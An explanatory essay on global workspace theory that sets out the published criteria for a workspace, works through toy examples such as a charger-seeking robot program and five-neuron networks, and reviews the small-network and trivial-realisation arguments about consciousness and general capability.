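# Simple systems that have a global workspace but little general capability

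## What a global workspace is and what counts as having one

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is an account of how a mind is organised and what makes some of its contents conscious. It holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes that work side by side and share one small store, the global workspace. Whatever enters the workspace goes out to the other processes, and a content is conscious when this happens to it. Computer scientists have also used the theory as a design for machines with general capability, meaning machines that could handle many kinds of task, including ones nobody built them for. By the published definitions, very small programs and networks that do very little can also have a global workspace. How much that counts against the design depends on what the definitions require.

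### Modules, competition and broadcast

The idea of a global workspace came from computing. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) traces it to the "blackboard" programs of Allen Newell and his co-workers, in which separate sources of knowledge shared a common store and together solved problems that none could solve alone. Baars tied that design to consciousness to explain matched pairs of conscious and unconscious processes, such as a skill before and after practice makes it automatic (Baars, 1997, *Global Workspace Theory*).

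Most writers call the specialised processes modules. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives everyday examples in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*. One module turns the sounds of a familiar language into words, another turns the intention to type a word into finger movements, and another retrieves the names of ancient Chinese philosophers from memory without also retrieving those of German ones. Modules run in parallel and mostly independently.

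The modules together produce far more than the workspace can hold, and this bottleneck forces their outputs to compete for a place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reconstruct Baars's account of this competition in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. Each signal has a level of activation, which several modules can raise by supporting the signal together. To stay in the workspace, a signal needs both high activation and positive feedback from the modules that receive it. The need for feedback explains habituation, in which people stop noticing a steady hum although their ears still register it. In binocular rivalry, a laboratory example of the competition, an experimenter shows each eye a different picture, and people see the two pictures alternately rather than both at once.

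In the theory, broadcast means that the winning content goes to all or many of the modules. Schwitzgebel's example is the name of the philosopher Zhuangzi. Someone who has just recalled the name can say it, type it, reason from it, or use it to read a scrawled note.

The workspace processes information serially, one item at a time. This makes it slow, but *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* argues that coherent action needs a serial stage, because an organism that acts coherently must produce its actions in series and so must select what matters most. Some information may also be combined only in the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Baars's example of word priming, in which an unnoticed glimpse of "dog" helps a person recognise "puppy" a few seconds later, but an unnoticed compound such as "potato soup" has no such effect. This suggests that combining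 the two meanings requires the workspace.

### The neural version and ignition

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with several colleagues, turned the theory into a hypothesis about the cortex. In their version, called the global neuronal workspace, the shared store is a network of neurons whose long fibres link distant brain regions. Content enters this network through a process they call ignition.

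Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, describe ignition in a simulated network with four areas, A to D, with A and B nearest the input. Every stimulus, however brief, set off a short pulse of firing in A and B. When a stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, activity spread to C and D, the higher areas excited the lower ones in return, and the loop sustained itself. The change was sudden and involved only part of the network. The neurons that fired all coded for one coherent object, while inhibition suppressed the neurons that coded for its rivals. Gaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, state that, under the theory, someone sees a thing consciously only if visual areas represent it explicitly in their firing, the representation is strong and lasting enough to reach a second stage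 of processing, and the resulting assembly of neurons ignites into self-sustaining activity across the brain.

Entry to the workspace is therefore all or nothing. Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain", in which there is no single workspace and a content can be more or less famous, available to some processes but not others.

Baars's later work is more abstract. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) defines a global workspace as "a functional hub of binding and propagation" in a population of loosely coupled signalling elements. The definition does not refer to neurons, so a computer program can satisfy it.

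### The four conditions of Butlin and colleagues

The usual checklist for deciding whether a machine has a workspace comes from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. In 2023 they drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, including four from global workspace theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call their work the most influential recent treatment of the question, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a newer framework for assessing AI consciousness, builds directly on it.

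First, the system must have several modules, which are specialised parts that can work in parallel. The modules need not be isolated from one another or have dedicated components, and they may become specialised through training.

The workspace must also have limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires a way to select what enters. It only has to hold less than the modules feeding it can produce together. A store with room for one number would meet this condition if it were fed by two modules that each produce a single number.

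The third condition is global broadcast, which means that the content is available to every module, including those that process input from outside. Information must therefore flow back as well as forward. A robot might have one module for vision and one for sound, both feeding a narrow channel that drives an arm. It would have modules and a bottleneck but no global broadcast, because nothing returns to the vision and sound modules.

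The last requirement is state-dependent attention. What the workspace holds now must influence what enters it next, so that the system can query its modules one after another during a complex task. For example, a person looking for lost keys keeps the keys in mind, which helps them remember the coat they wore yesterday, and that memory leads them to look in the hall.

The conditions are ordered from weakest to strongest. A system that meets only some of them has a partial workspace, and the more it meets, the more complete its workspace is.

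### Three other lists

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) describe how to build a workspace out of neural networks. Each module is a network with a latent space, a compact numerical code for whatever the network deals with, such as the features of objects or the meanings of words. Since every module has its own code, the workspace must translate between them, and VanRullen and Kanai propose to train it mainly by cycle consistency. If T turns code A into code B and U turns B back into A, training adjusts both until U(T(x)) is as close as possible to x, an item in code A. This needs no examples that pair an item in one code with its counterpart in the other.

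When attention selects a module, the workspace copies that module's state and immediately translates it for all the others. A module doesn't have to act on what it receives. For example, seeing a tiger brings up the word "tiger" and a plan to flee, but fleeing begins only if the motor module is connected to the workspace at that moment.

The Perceiver is a general-purpose neural network whose designers were not trying to build a workspace. In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) asked whether it has one anyway by looking for four abilities: interacting with a changing set of modules, attending to them selectively, maintaining information over time, and manipulating that information.

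Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared these lists with that of Butlin and colleagues and found each too strict in some respect. Their main method was to imagine a conscious being, remove one condition, and ask whether the being would still be conscious. A person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand surely would be, so the workspace needs no fixed size. A person would also remain conscious after gaining a module that can send to the workspace but receives nothing back, so broadcast need only reach "sufficiently many" modules. They dropped learned translation because it is unclear whether the human workspace was ever trained this way. They still required competition for entry to the workspace and processing within it that makes its contents more coherent.

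| Requirement | Butlin and colleagues | VanRullen and Kanai | Juliani and colleagues | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Yes | Yes, in their text: much smaller than all the modules' codes together | Not listed | Bottleneck at the entrance, no fixed size for the store |
| Reach of broadcast | All modules | Translated for all, taken in by those connected | Relevant modules | Sufficiently many modules |
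| Workspace content influences selection | Yes | Described, for a workspace that holds the current task | Selective attention, no more specific | Yes |
| Processing inside the workspace | Unclear how much | Translation only | Yes, of any kind | Yes, including work towards coherence |
| Maintenance over time | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Changing set of modules | No | No, though connections change | Yes | No |
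| Learned translation between modules | No | Yes | No | No |

One entry in the table departs from the literature. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read VanRullen and Kanai as setting no limit on capacity, but VanRullen and Kanai describe a bottleneck that forces inputs to compete. The table has no row for ignition because none of the lists requires the sudden, all-or-nothing kind. Juliani and colleagues do use the term, but for reading information into the workspace. The checklists therefore omit the most distinctive part of the neural theory, which makes a system that meets them easier to build.

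The thought experiments behind the most permissive list also test only for consciousness. Perhaps a person with ten thousand items in mind would still be conscious, but a tight bottleneck could nevertheless be useful for learning or planning. A condition could be unnecessary for consciousness but essential for capability, so a list that is right for one question may not suit the other.

### What is missing from all four lists

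None of the lists sets a minimum size beyond VanRullen and Kanai's requirement of at least two modules, and they leave open when joining two or three modalities creates a "global workspace". Butlin and colleagues refer to complex tasks without saying how complex. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered requiring rich content but rejected the idea, arguing that someone who lost visual experience and kept only vaguer, conceptual awareness would still be conscious. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis (2025) thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that the theory lacks a principled formal way to determine whether an arbitrary system has a global workspace, or even what exactly counts as broadcasting. Toy systems, which are simple enough to understand completely and serve one narrow task or a demonstration, can therefore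 count as having one.

The gap matters most for the modules. VanRullen and Kanai write that the choice of modules determines what the whole system can do but does not affect their other principles. If they are right, two systems can meet the same conditions even though one joins sight, language and a model of the physical world and the other joins two light sensors.

### Consciousness, capability and what would count as evidence

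People use these lists to support two different claims. The first is about consciousness. Schwitzgebel states its full form as the claim that a thought or representation is conscious if and only if it is in the global workspace. Albantakis borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Birch between a cautious reading, which covers only healthy adult humans, and an ambitious one, which extends to other systems, including machines. Schwitzgebel doubts that evidence from humans, or even from all vertebrates, could establish the theory for every possible system.

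The other claim is about capability. VanRullen and Kanai write that the power to bring any combination of modules into the workspace as a task demands is "exactly what is required of a general-purpose cognitive architecture". But they say the combinations become virtually limitless only "when enough diverse modules are available", and they describe the whole as a path towards general intelligence, which is weaker than a guarantee. They also keep the two claims separate, since the advantages they list do not depend on the system having any experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) examines the popular assumption that machines will become aware and highly intelligent together. According to an abstract of Juliani's talk on that work, posted by World Wide, global workspace theory and two other theories each relate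 conscious function to "some aspect" of domain-general intelligence, which is much less than all of it.

Albantakis observes that consciousness and intelligence seem closely connected in living things, so claims about one are easily confused with claims about the other. Anyone can test a five-part network's capability by giving it a new task, but nobody can confirm from outside whether it has experience.

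Under either claim, a workspace could be sufficient, necessary, or both. A condition is sufficient for a result if the result occurs whenever the condition is present, and necessary if the result never occurs without it. Yeast, for example, is neither sufficient nor necessary for risen bread, because a jar of yeast is not a loaf and soda bread rises without yeast. Each case is a dissociation, meaning that one of two things is present while the other is absent. Yeast still makes ordinary dough rise when flour, water and warmth are also present, and without it that dough bakes into a dense loaf.

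A small system with a workspace and hardly any abilities counts against the claim that a workspace is sufficient for general capability. It doesn't show whether a workspace is necessary; a capable system without one would test that. To learn whether a workspace helps when the other components are in place, researchers have to remove it from a working system and measure what the system can no longer do.

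## The smallest program and network that meet the conditions

A short computer program can pass the usual checklist of modules, a limited workspace, global broadcast and state-dependent attention, and so can a handful of model neurons.

### A robot that looks for its charger

A hypothetical program of about twenty lines steers a small wheeled robot. It has four modules of a few lines each, one each for the robot's heat sensor, battery gauge, light sensor and pair of wheels. The robot's charger stands somewhere in the room with a lamp on top.

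The workspace is a single variable that holds one message at a time. The possible messages are "too warm", "battery low", "lamp to the left" and "lamp to the right", and at the start the variable is empty. At every step each of the three sensor modules turns its reading into a bid, a number for how urgent its message is. The program puts the message with the highest bid into the workspace, where it replaces the old one, and passes it to all four modules. They respond by fixed rules:

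- A sensor module whose own message has just gone out bids only 0.2 in the next step.
- The light module adds 0.4 to its bid if the message is "battery low".
- The wheels turn towards the lamp if the message gives its direction, back away if the message is "too warm", and otherwise carry on as before.

Suppose the readings stay at 0.6 for heat, 0.7 for the battery and 0.5 for light.

| Step | Workspace beforehand | Heat bid | Battery bid | Light bid | Message that wins | Wheels |
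|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Battery low | Carry on |
| 2 | Battery low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | Lamp to the left | Turn left |
| 3 | Lamp to the left | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Battery low | Carry on |
| 4 | Battery low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | Lamp to the left | Turn left |

In step 1 the battery module has the highest bid, so "battery low" goes out to every module. In step 2 its bid falls to 0.2 because the message has already gone out, which is a crude form of habituation. The same message raises the light module's bid from 0.5 to 0.9, so that module wins and the wheels turn towards the charger's lamp. After that the two messages alternate, and the robot reaches the charger through small corrections.

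The extra 0.4 is essential. Without it, heat would win step 2 by 0.6 to 0.5 and the wheels would back away from a warm spot. The battery would win again in step 3 and heat again in step 4. The light module would never get a message into the workspace, and the robot's battery would run out even though the lamp was visible. A real emergency can still interrupt the search, since a heat reading of 0.95 beats every other bid in the table.

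### Checking the program against the checklist

The program has a limited workspace. Three sensor modules each produce a message at every step, but the workspace holds only the one with the highest bid.

The system also clearly meets the global broadcast condition. Every message reaches all four modules, including the three that take in information from outside, and can change what those three do next. The heat module doesn't use "battery low", but the condition only requires that the content be available to it.

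A critic could argue that the modules are too simple to count as specialised processing. Each does one kind of work, and none depends on another's result within the same step, so four separate chips could run them side by side. But the heat module only turns one number into another, and may be little more than a thermometer. The part of a human mind that turns speech into words does far more. The checklist has no minimum for how much processing a module must do, so a critic who wants to exclude the robot needs a standard from outside the checklist.

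The extra 0.4 provides state-dependent attention, because what the workspace holds now affects what enters next. The condition also mentions querying modules in succession to perform complex tasks. "Battery low" works as a query to the light module, whose answer then goes to the wheels. A critic could reasonably say that a two-step task isn't complex. The builder could lengthen the task, for example by putting the charger behind a door that opens with a switch and adding a rule for each stage. The longer chain of rules would look more complex, but it wouldn't make the robot more flexible, because the builder would still have written every rule by hand.

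The program fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list of conditions outright, because the robot's variable only stores whatever the program last put there and doesn't process it.

### The charger beeps instead

The next test replaces the lamp with a beep from the charger. The robot needs a microphone for this test to be fair, so a fifth module picks up sound and bids 0.5 with the message "beep to the right". Daylight from a window keeps the light reading at 0.5. In step 2 the bids are 0.6 for heat, 0.2 for the battery, 0.5 for sound and 0.9 for light. Light wins as before, and the robot drives to the window.

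The program fails even though it meets the checklist as well as it did before. Its bottleneck is tighter, since four sensor modules now compete for one place. Broadcast also works, but when "battery low" reaches the sound module, that module has no rule for it. To get the robot to its charger, the builder has to move the extra 0.4 from the light module to the sound module and give the wheels a rule for beeps. A generally capable system would cope with the change of signal without that sort of redesign.

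Nothing in the program detects the mistake either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, drawing on Baars, list four benefits of consciousness according to workspace theory: it ranks information by importance, keeps the contents of central thought coherent, recruits several unconscious processes for one problem, and allows a system to correct its errors. The robot ranks its messages and recruits its light sensor and wheels for one task, but it cannot correct its errors. As the battery drains, its bid rises and the program broadcasts "battery low" again. Each broadcast adds 0.4 to the light module's bid and sends the robot back towards the window.

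### Five neurons

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise an even smaller candidate, made up of five neurons, as an objection to their own view that meeting their conditions is enough for consciousness.

| Neuron | Role | Receives from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First perceptual module | Its own stimulus, and neuron 4 | Neuron 3 |
| 2 | Second perceptual module | A different stimulus, and neuron 4 | Neuron 3 |
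| 3 | Workspace: controls ignition | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 4 |
| 4 | Workspace: handles processing | Neuron 3 | Neuron 5, and back to neurons 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Action module | Neuron 4 | A robotic limb |

They give no connection strengths and no rule for when a neuron fires, and say only that such a network "might come close" to their conditions. To see how close, we can assume the simplest rule, under which each neuron is either on or off at every step. Neuron 1 responds to light and neuron 2 to touch.

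The network has modules that work in parallel, and its broadcast reaches all of them, but it has no way to select one signal over another. If neuron 3 switches on whenever at least one sensory neuron is on, light and touch together have the same effect as light alone. If neuron 3 needs both inputs, neither light nor touch alone switches it on.

The broadcast also carries very little information. A single on-off unit can send only two messages, on and off, which here mean roughly "something happened" and "nothing happened". The limb gets the same signal whether light or touch triggered it. A workspace of *n* on-off units can hold 2ⁿ messages, so two units allow four and three allow eight. A workspace that can report light, touch or neither needs three messages and therefore at least two units. The wheeled robot's workspace has four messages and an empty state, five states in all, so it would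 need three units.

The limit of two messages applies only if the neurons are simple switches, which real neurons are not. Suppose neurons 3 and 4 can fire at different strengths, and touch has twice the effect of light. Light alone then produces a level of 1, touch alone 2, and both together 3. The limb could then respond differently to each case, but the two signals would still not compete, because level 3 carries both.

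A limited form of state-dependent attention is possible. The feedback from neuron 4 could excite neuron 1 and inhibit neuron 2, so that activity in the workspace favours light over touch in the next round. But because the units are only on or off, neuron 4 would have this effect whichever stimulus had switched it on. The robot does better, because only the "battery low" message boosts its light module.

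The remaining condition is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's requirement that the workspace maintain and process its contents. If the feedback is strong enough to switch neuron 1 on by itself, one brief flash starts a pulse that cycles from neuron 1 to 3 to 4 and back, reaching neuron 4 every third step forever. This is a sort of memory, but nothing can end it. If the feedback is weaker, neuron 4 goes silent two steps after the sensory neuron does. The only processing neuron 4 can do is to copy, reverse or ignore its single on-off input. It cannot make its contents more coherent, because it never holds two that could conflict.

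Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a few more neurons might be enough to satisfy their conditions completely. They don't say how to connect them, but rewiring the existing five neurons comes close to meeting the conditions. The two sensory neurons and the action neuron stay, and the other two are replaced with one workspace neuron for light and one for touch. Each workspace neuron sends its signal to the rest of the network, excites itself and inhibits the other. Whichever signal arrives first then stays in the workspace and blocks the other, so the network has real competition, some memory and three possible messages. The active neuron's firing must fade after a while, or the first signal would never leave, and one connection must be slightly stronger than the other to settle ties. A sixth neuron could switch on only when touch arrives while the workspace is holding light, and broadcast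 that combination as a separate message. On a generous reading, six neurons would then meet all the conditions.

### Two neurons and a small loop

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) are more confident about a similar network. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, a review of 13 theories, they write that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace fulfil the criteria of global workspace theory. "Recurrent" means that the connections form a loop, so activity can circulate after the stimulus has gone.

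They again give only a sketch of the network. They don't say how many neurons the workspace contains or how to wire them, although they cite Herzog and others (2007), who found that many theories count networks of fewer than ten neurons as conscious. If the neurons are on-off units, the workspace needs at least two for its broadcast to show which of the two peripheral neurons won, or that neither did. That makes at least four neurons altogether.

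The difference in confidence comes mostly from what each pair of criteria requires of the workspace. Doerig and colleagues start from what they call the simplest version of the model, in which peripheral neurons project to central neurons, which bind the information together and broadcast it to the whole network. The same network of this size can satisfy that version but not Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's stricter list.

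Doerig and colleagues reproduce a six-neuron network, published by Wilson in 2003, that explains the switching between pictures in binocular rivalry. They regard it as a model of rivalry, not of consciousness, because a theory of consciousness has to explain many other phenomena too. They claim only that the smaller network satisfies the workspace theory as stated, which they take to be a problem for the theory.

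Nobody in this exchange supplies a complete wiring diagram for the smallest workspace. This is a little odd, because researchers who work on integrated information theory, a rival account that ties consciousness to the cause-and-effect structure of a system, routinely supply one for their own toy networks. According to Albantakis, one of these researchers, a typical toy network has three to six on-off units with exact rules for how each one changes. She notes that the brain simulations based on workspace theory were meant to explain particular neural and psychological findings, not to find the smallest sufficient mechanism. Anyone who wants to check a five-neuron workspace must therefore choose the connections, and that choice can affect whether the network meets the conditions.

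### Why so little is enough

All these systems meet as many of the usual conditions as they do because every condition concerns how information is routed. The conditions cover where information comes from, which of it gets through and where it goes, but not what it is about, how much knowledge a module contains, or how well the module performs its task.

This kind of routing takes little computation. In the robot, selection requires comparing three numbers, broadcast requires one shared variable, and state-dependent attention requires one addition. Similar arrangements may be common in nature. Doerig and colleagues point out that the immune system can be seen as having a workspace structure with broadcasting, and so can the vegetative nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and digestion.

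The conditions concern what happens inside a system, so its behaviour may not show whether it meets them. A program with no workspace could also take the robot to its lamp, using two ordinary instructions: back away if the heat is dangerous, and otherwise turn towards the light if the battery is low. Albantakis raises a more extreme version of this problem. If a workspace is defined purely by its function, even a giant table that lists an output for every input might count as having one, and nobody has worked out which behaviour would establish whether a system has a workspace.

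A forum post about machine consciousness, *Google could build a conscious AI in three months*, also describes the workspace as an architecture that routes information. The post expresses doubt about the literal claim in its title but defends something close to it. It argues that to build a workspace, programmers only need to give modules the right rules for access to a shared store. The modules don't have to be complex or work well, so a small team could build a crude version quickly, and could have done so in 1990. The post compares this to building a robot with legs, which engineers could easily do even if the robot fell over whenever it tried to walk. It would still have legs.

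The post has one requirement beyond access, which is that modules must be able to use what they receive. The messages therefore need a form that different modules can work with. This is easy for the wheeled robot, because there are four fixed messages and the builder has decided in advance what each module does with them. It becomes hard when the messages have to cover things the builder did not foresee. Even the Conscious Turing Machine, a deliberately minimal design that Blum and Blum proposed in 2021 as a simple mathematical version of workspace theory, has this difficulty. Albantakis writes that its broadcasts depend on Brainish, an expressive inner language for speech, vision and sensations whose details remain to be developed.

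Routing stays simple even when the modules are powerful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose adding a workspace to a language agent, a program that uses a large language model to form plans and act on them. They divide the agent's memory into separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A selection rule picks 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 come from the remaining modules, ranked by importance, relevance and recency. They call the changes "technically trivial" because current technology is enough to make them and the language model needs no new training. The selection rule plays much the same role as the comparison of bids in the robot. The agent's ability to make a plan or understand a sentence would still come from the unchanged language model.

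## The argument from simple systems and the replies to it

Critics of theories of consciousness use systems as small as the five-neuron network to argue that the theories' criteria are too easy to meet. They have published this argument since at least 2007, nearly always about consciousness. The argument is more damaging to claims about general capability, because anyone can check what a small system can do.

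### A tiny network for each theory

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that, for each model they discuss, a very small neural network can have the required features without being conscious. They give five main examples.

| Neurons | Arrangement | What the model takes to matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Each connects to the other | Recurrent processing |
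| 2 | A sensory neuron drives an output neuron that switches a heater, as in a thermostat | A closed loop of perception and action |
| 3 | All interconnected and firing together | Synchronised or oscillating activity |
| 7 | Three competing neurons, three input neurons that connect to all of them, and one neuron that sets how close a match the network demands | Competition with a single winner, which settles into a stable state with its inputs |
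| 9 | Three groups of three, with weak links between the groups | Complexity of the connections |

The nine-neuron network takes the most work. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed to measure complexity by looking for a cluster of neurons that has only loose ties to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. The weak links between groups provide the loose ties. For the repertoire, Herzog and colleagues give each neuron 2ᵖ possible states, which *p* binary digits can describe. The three neurons of a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, halving the time at each vote. The total is

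100 + 50 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds,

so the group always finishes within 200 milliseconds, however large *p* is. But this only moves the complexity from the network into the neurons. With *p* = 10, each neuron has 1,024 states and the last vote takes about 0.2 milliseconds, which is less than the length of a typical nerve impulse. The network is small if we count neurons and not at all small if we count states.

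These examples count only against a theory that claims its mechanism is sufficient for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, whose work underlies the seven-neuron network, held that all conscious states are resonant, meaning that the winning neurons and their inputs keep each other active. As Herzog and colleagues note, he did not claim that all resonant states are conscious, so an unconscious network that resonates does not contradict his view.

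A theorist might answer that consciousness also needs attention, cognition, many neurons or a certain complexity, and Herzog and colleagues consider each possibility. Attention requires only one extra input from a second group of neurons, which can also be tiny. Their example of cognition is a basic calculator, which finds the square root of 2 better than most people do and is presumably not conscious. To test whether the number of neurons matters, they imagine ten billion in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no obvious reason why the line should be more capable of consciousness than three neurons. For complexity, they return to the network of nine. They conclude that these features may well be necessary but are not sufficient, and they propose the small network argument as a benchmark for every future model.

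Herzog and colleagues barely discuss workspace theory in the paper. They mention a theory of perception that its authors had combined with a workspace-like model, but their reply concerns attention, not broadcast. They never build a workspace. Their seven-neuron network comes closest, since it selects a winner and sends activity back to the inputs, but they don't say what specialised work the inputs do or what else would receive the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite the paper for the idea that about ten neurons are enough to separate global from local processing, although it describes no network that does this. The case against workspace theory in particular relies on later examples.

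### From examples to an argument

Henry Shevlin, in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, a short undated paper, puts the worry in a general form. A trivial realisation is a very simple system that meets every condition a theory states. His argument has three premises:

1. According to some theory, any system that implements a certain mechanism has conscious states.
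2. Someone could build or design a simple system that implements this mechanism.
3. That simple system is not conscious.

It follows that the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness and that the theory is false. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the theory as stated has to reject the second or third premise.

Someone who thinks that consciousness has a biological basis that nobody yet understands need not accept the first premise, and can decline to judge whether a robot is conscious. But if consciousness is a specific kind of information processing, such as global broadcast, the only open question about the robot is whether it does that processing. Shevlin calls theories that take this view cognitive theories, and he counts global workspace theory among them.

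He offers the second premise as a conditional, asking whether we should conclude that a theory is false if someone found a trivial realisation of it. He doesn't construct one for each theory, but he gives two reasons to expect that they exist. The first is that the mechanisms are fairly high-level, and an engineer can apparently implement them without giving the system drives, sensorimotor skills or general intelligence. He adds that workspace theorists give no reason to think that having a workspace requires complex or intelligent behaviour. The second is a precedent from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed that a large number of simple logic gates, wired in a regular pattern, would score arbitrarily high on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. The robot that looks for its charger is a trivial realisation of workspace theory, at least if the four conditions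 of Butlin and colleagues fully define a workspace.

Shevlin gives no separate defence of the third premise. He relies on the criteria people already use to judge whether something is conscious, and gives "some degree of general intelligence" as an example.

Herzog and colleagues give one network per theory, so a theorist could still hold that consciousness needs recurrence, competition and complexity all at once. Derek Shiller's forum post *Google could build a conscious AI in three months* fills this gap. He thinks a small team could build a system that satisfies the leading theories together, leaving aside integrated information theory, which he finds implausible. In the comments, he imagines a product with perceptual faculties, a global workspace, a way of tracking its own attention, and representations of its own internal states that it uses to decide what to do. A commenter guessed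 that this would take fewer than a thousand neurons, and very probably a hundred or fewer, if one neuron can stand for an internal state and another for a representation of that state. Shiller replied that this would require an extremely simplistic theory of representation, so the system he defends is easy to build but need not be tiny.

Shiller also suggests why consciousness and intelligence seem to go together in animals. The architecture behind consciousness may be most useful to a creature that is already intelligent, so natural selection would produce the two together. Engineers, however, can build either without the other. The same reasoning applies to workspaces and capability. If workspaces evolved only in brains that already had many good modules, flexible animals would have workspaces even if the workspace contributed little to their flexibility.

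### Accepting that the simple system is conscious

Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, replied to Aaronson by accepting that the logic gates would be conscious. *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* (Michel and Lau, 2020) says that the theory's proponents ended up accepting that even a set of inactive gates would be conscious. A workspace theorist could likewise accept that the charger robot would be conscious.

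Shevlin doesn't dismiss this, since a true theory may well have surprising results, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks. Many people would say that a simple robot has memory or that it learns, but calling it conscious is different, because many people will then feel that it has some moral status and that we might wrong it by switching it off. He also points out that many philosophers expect a theory of consciousness to put our existing judgements in order so that we can settle the borderline cases, which a theory does badly if it overturns one of the firmest of those judgements.

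Another problem is how small consciousnesses would combine. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate networks of three neurons, each conscious, and ask what happens when someone connects them. There might then be one consciousness, still two, or several new ones made up of different coalitions of neurons. The idea that small networks are conscious gives no reason to prefer any of these answers, and it doesn't explain why a human brain has one unified experience rather than thousands of small ones.

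Albantakis is far more willing to accept simple conscious systems. She argues that any principled theory must imply that some minimal system is conscious, if only minimally, and she traces our discomfort about such systems to our habit of linking consciousness with intelligence. This argument favors the theory she works on, integrated information theory, whose proponents openly accept this result. But she also points out a difficulty specific to workspaces, which is that global workspace theory has no principle for determining how a small workspace's experience differs from a large one's, or for choosing between overlapping workspaces. In the charger robot, for example, the remaining modules and the shared variable still meet the four conditions if we ignore the heat module. Someone who says that the robot is conscious must then decide whether this smaller system inside it is conscious too.

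The simplest version of workspace theory seems to imply that some simple systems are conscious. Schwitzgebel describes an autonomous vehicle with several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub that connects them, and says that anyone who doubts that such a vehicle would be conscious cannot straightforwardly accept that version. He mentions that the theory becomes easier to accept if "conscious" means only "accessible in a global workspace". The vehicle would then be conscious by definition, but we still wouldn't know whether there is anything it is like to be the vehicle, which is what most people wanted to know.

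### Denying that the system has a real workspace

A theorist can also reject the second premise by saying that the simple system only appears to meet the theory's conditions. Shevlin illustrates this with higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious if the creature has a thought about that state. A computer scientist might connect a camera to a unit that models the surroundings, then add a second unit that records the first one's state. Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that these records are not thoughts, since "thought" is an ordinary word and they never agreed to count every internal record as one.

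Shevlin thinks this answer is harder to give for a global workspace. Nobody had a concept of a global workspace before the theory, so the term means whatever the theorists said it means. If they described a limited store that broadcasts to specialised processes, and an engineer builds one, the theorists can't easily reply that it isn't a real global workspace. Even where theorists can give this answer, it may only postpone the problem, because once they explain what a real thought is, the engineer may be able to build that too.

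I would not rule the reply out for workspaces, though.

The published conditions use words that already had ordinary meanings, such as "attention", "specialised" and "complex tasks", so a critic of the charger robot can ask whether adding 0.4 to a bid is attention in any ordinary sense. Workspace modellers have also been careful about what they claim. Albantakis reports that Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their simple neural model was not meant as "an exhaustive description of a 'conscious workspace'", though readers can't tell from a disclaimer of this kind what is missing.

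Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, shows how hard it is to fill in the missing part. "Global" broadcast implies that many different systems receive the message, and in a healthy adult these include systems for speech, planning, and understanding other people's minds. If an injury destroys speech, and then also the understanding of other minds, at some point what remains may be too little to make anything conscious, but the theory doesn't specify where. Very simple robots are conscious if any broadcast network is enough, while no non-human animal is conscious if the full human set is required. To draw the line somewhere in between, we would first have to know which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious, but the theory was supposed to answer that question.

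### Limiting the theory to humans

Theorists can instead agree that the robot has a workspace and isn't conscious, but say that their theory was only ever about people. Birch calls this the cautious reading and thinks it is the most natural one. The robot is a problem only for the ambitious reading.

Michel and Lau use three terms to draw a related distinction between strong and weak versions of a theory. A marker is any evidence that helps us tell whether someone is conscious. A neural correlate is the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience. A constituent is what consciousness is, in the way that water is H₂O. As an example of confusing these, they say that proponents of workspace theory took a brain wave called the P3b for a correlate of consciousness. Later experiments found that the wave was neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, though doctors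 can still use it as a marker in some patients.

Michel and Lau work out the distinction between strong and weak versions in detail only for integrated information theory. The strong version identifies consciousness with integrated information, while the weak version only uses measures of integrated information to detect it. They argue that success in detecting consciousness does not support the strong version, because the measures might be picking up differences in cognition between people who are awake and people who are not. On a weak workspace theory, broadcast would likewise be a good sign of consciousness in a human brain. An unconscious robot with a workspace would not refute that theory, because the theory covers only human brains.

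If a workspace produces consciousness in people but not in simple robots, the theory explains much less. As Shevlin points out, people must then have something else that matters, and the theory doesn't explain what it is.

The forum post *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* originally argued that theories like global workspace theory cannot rule out that almost everything is conscious. In October 2022 its author added a note conceding that workspace theory is better understood as describing what accompanies consciousness in human brains, and said that this also counts against the theory.

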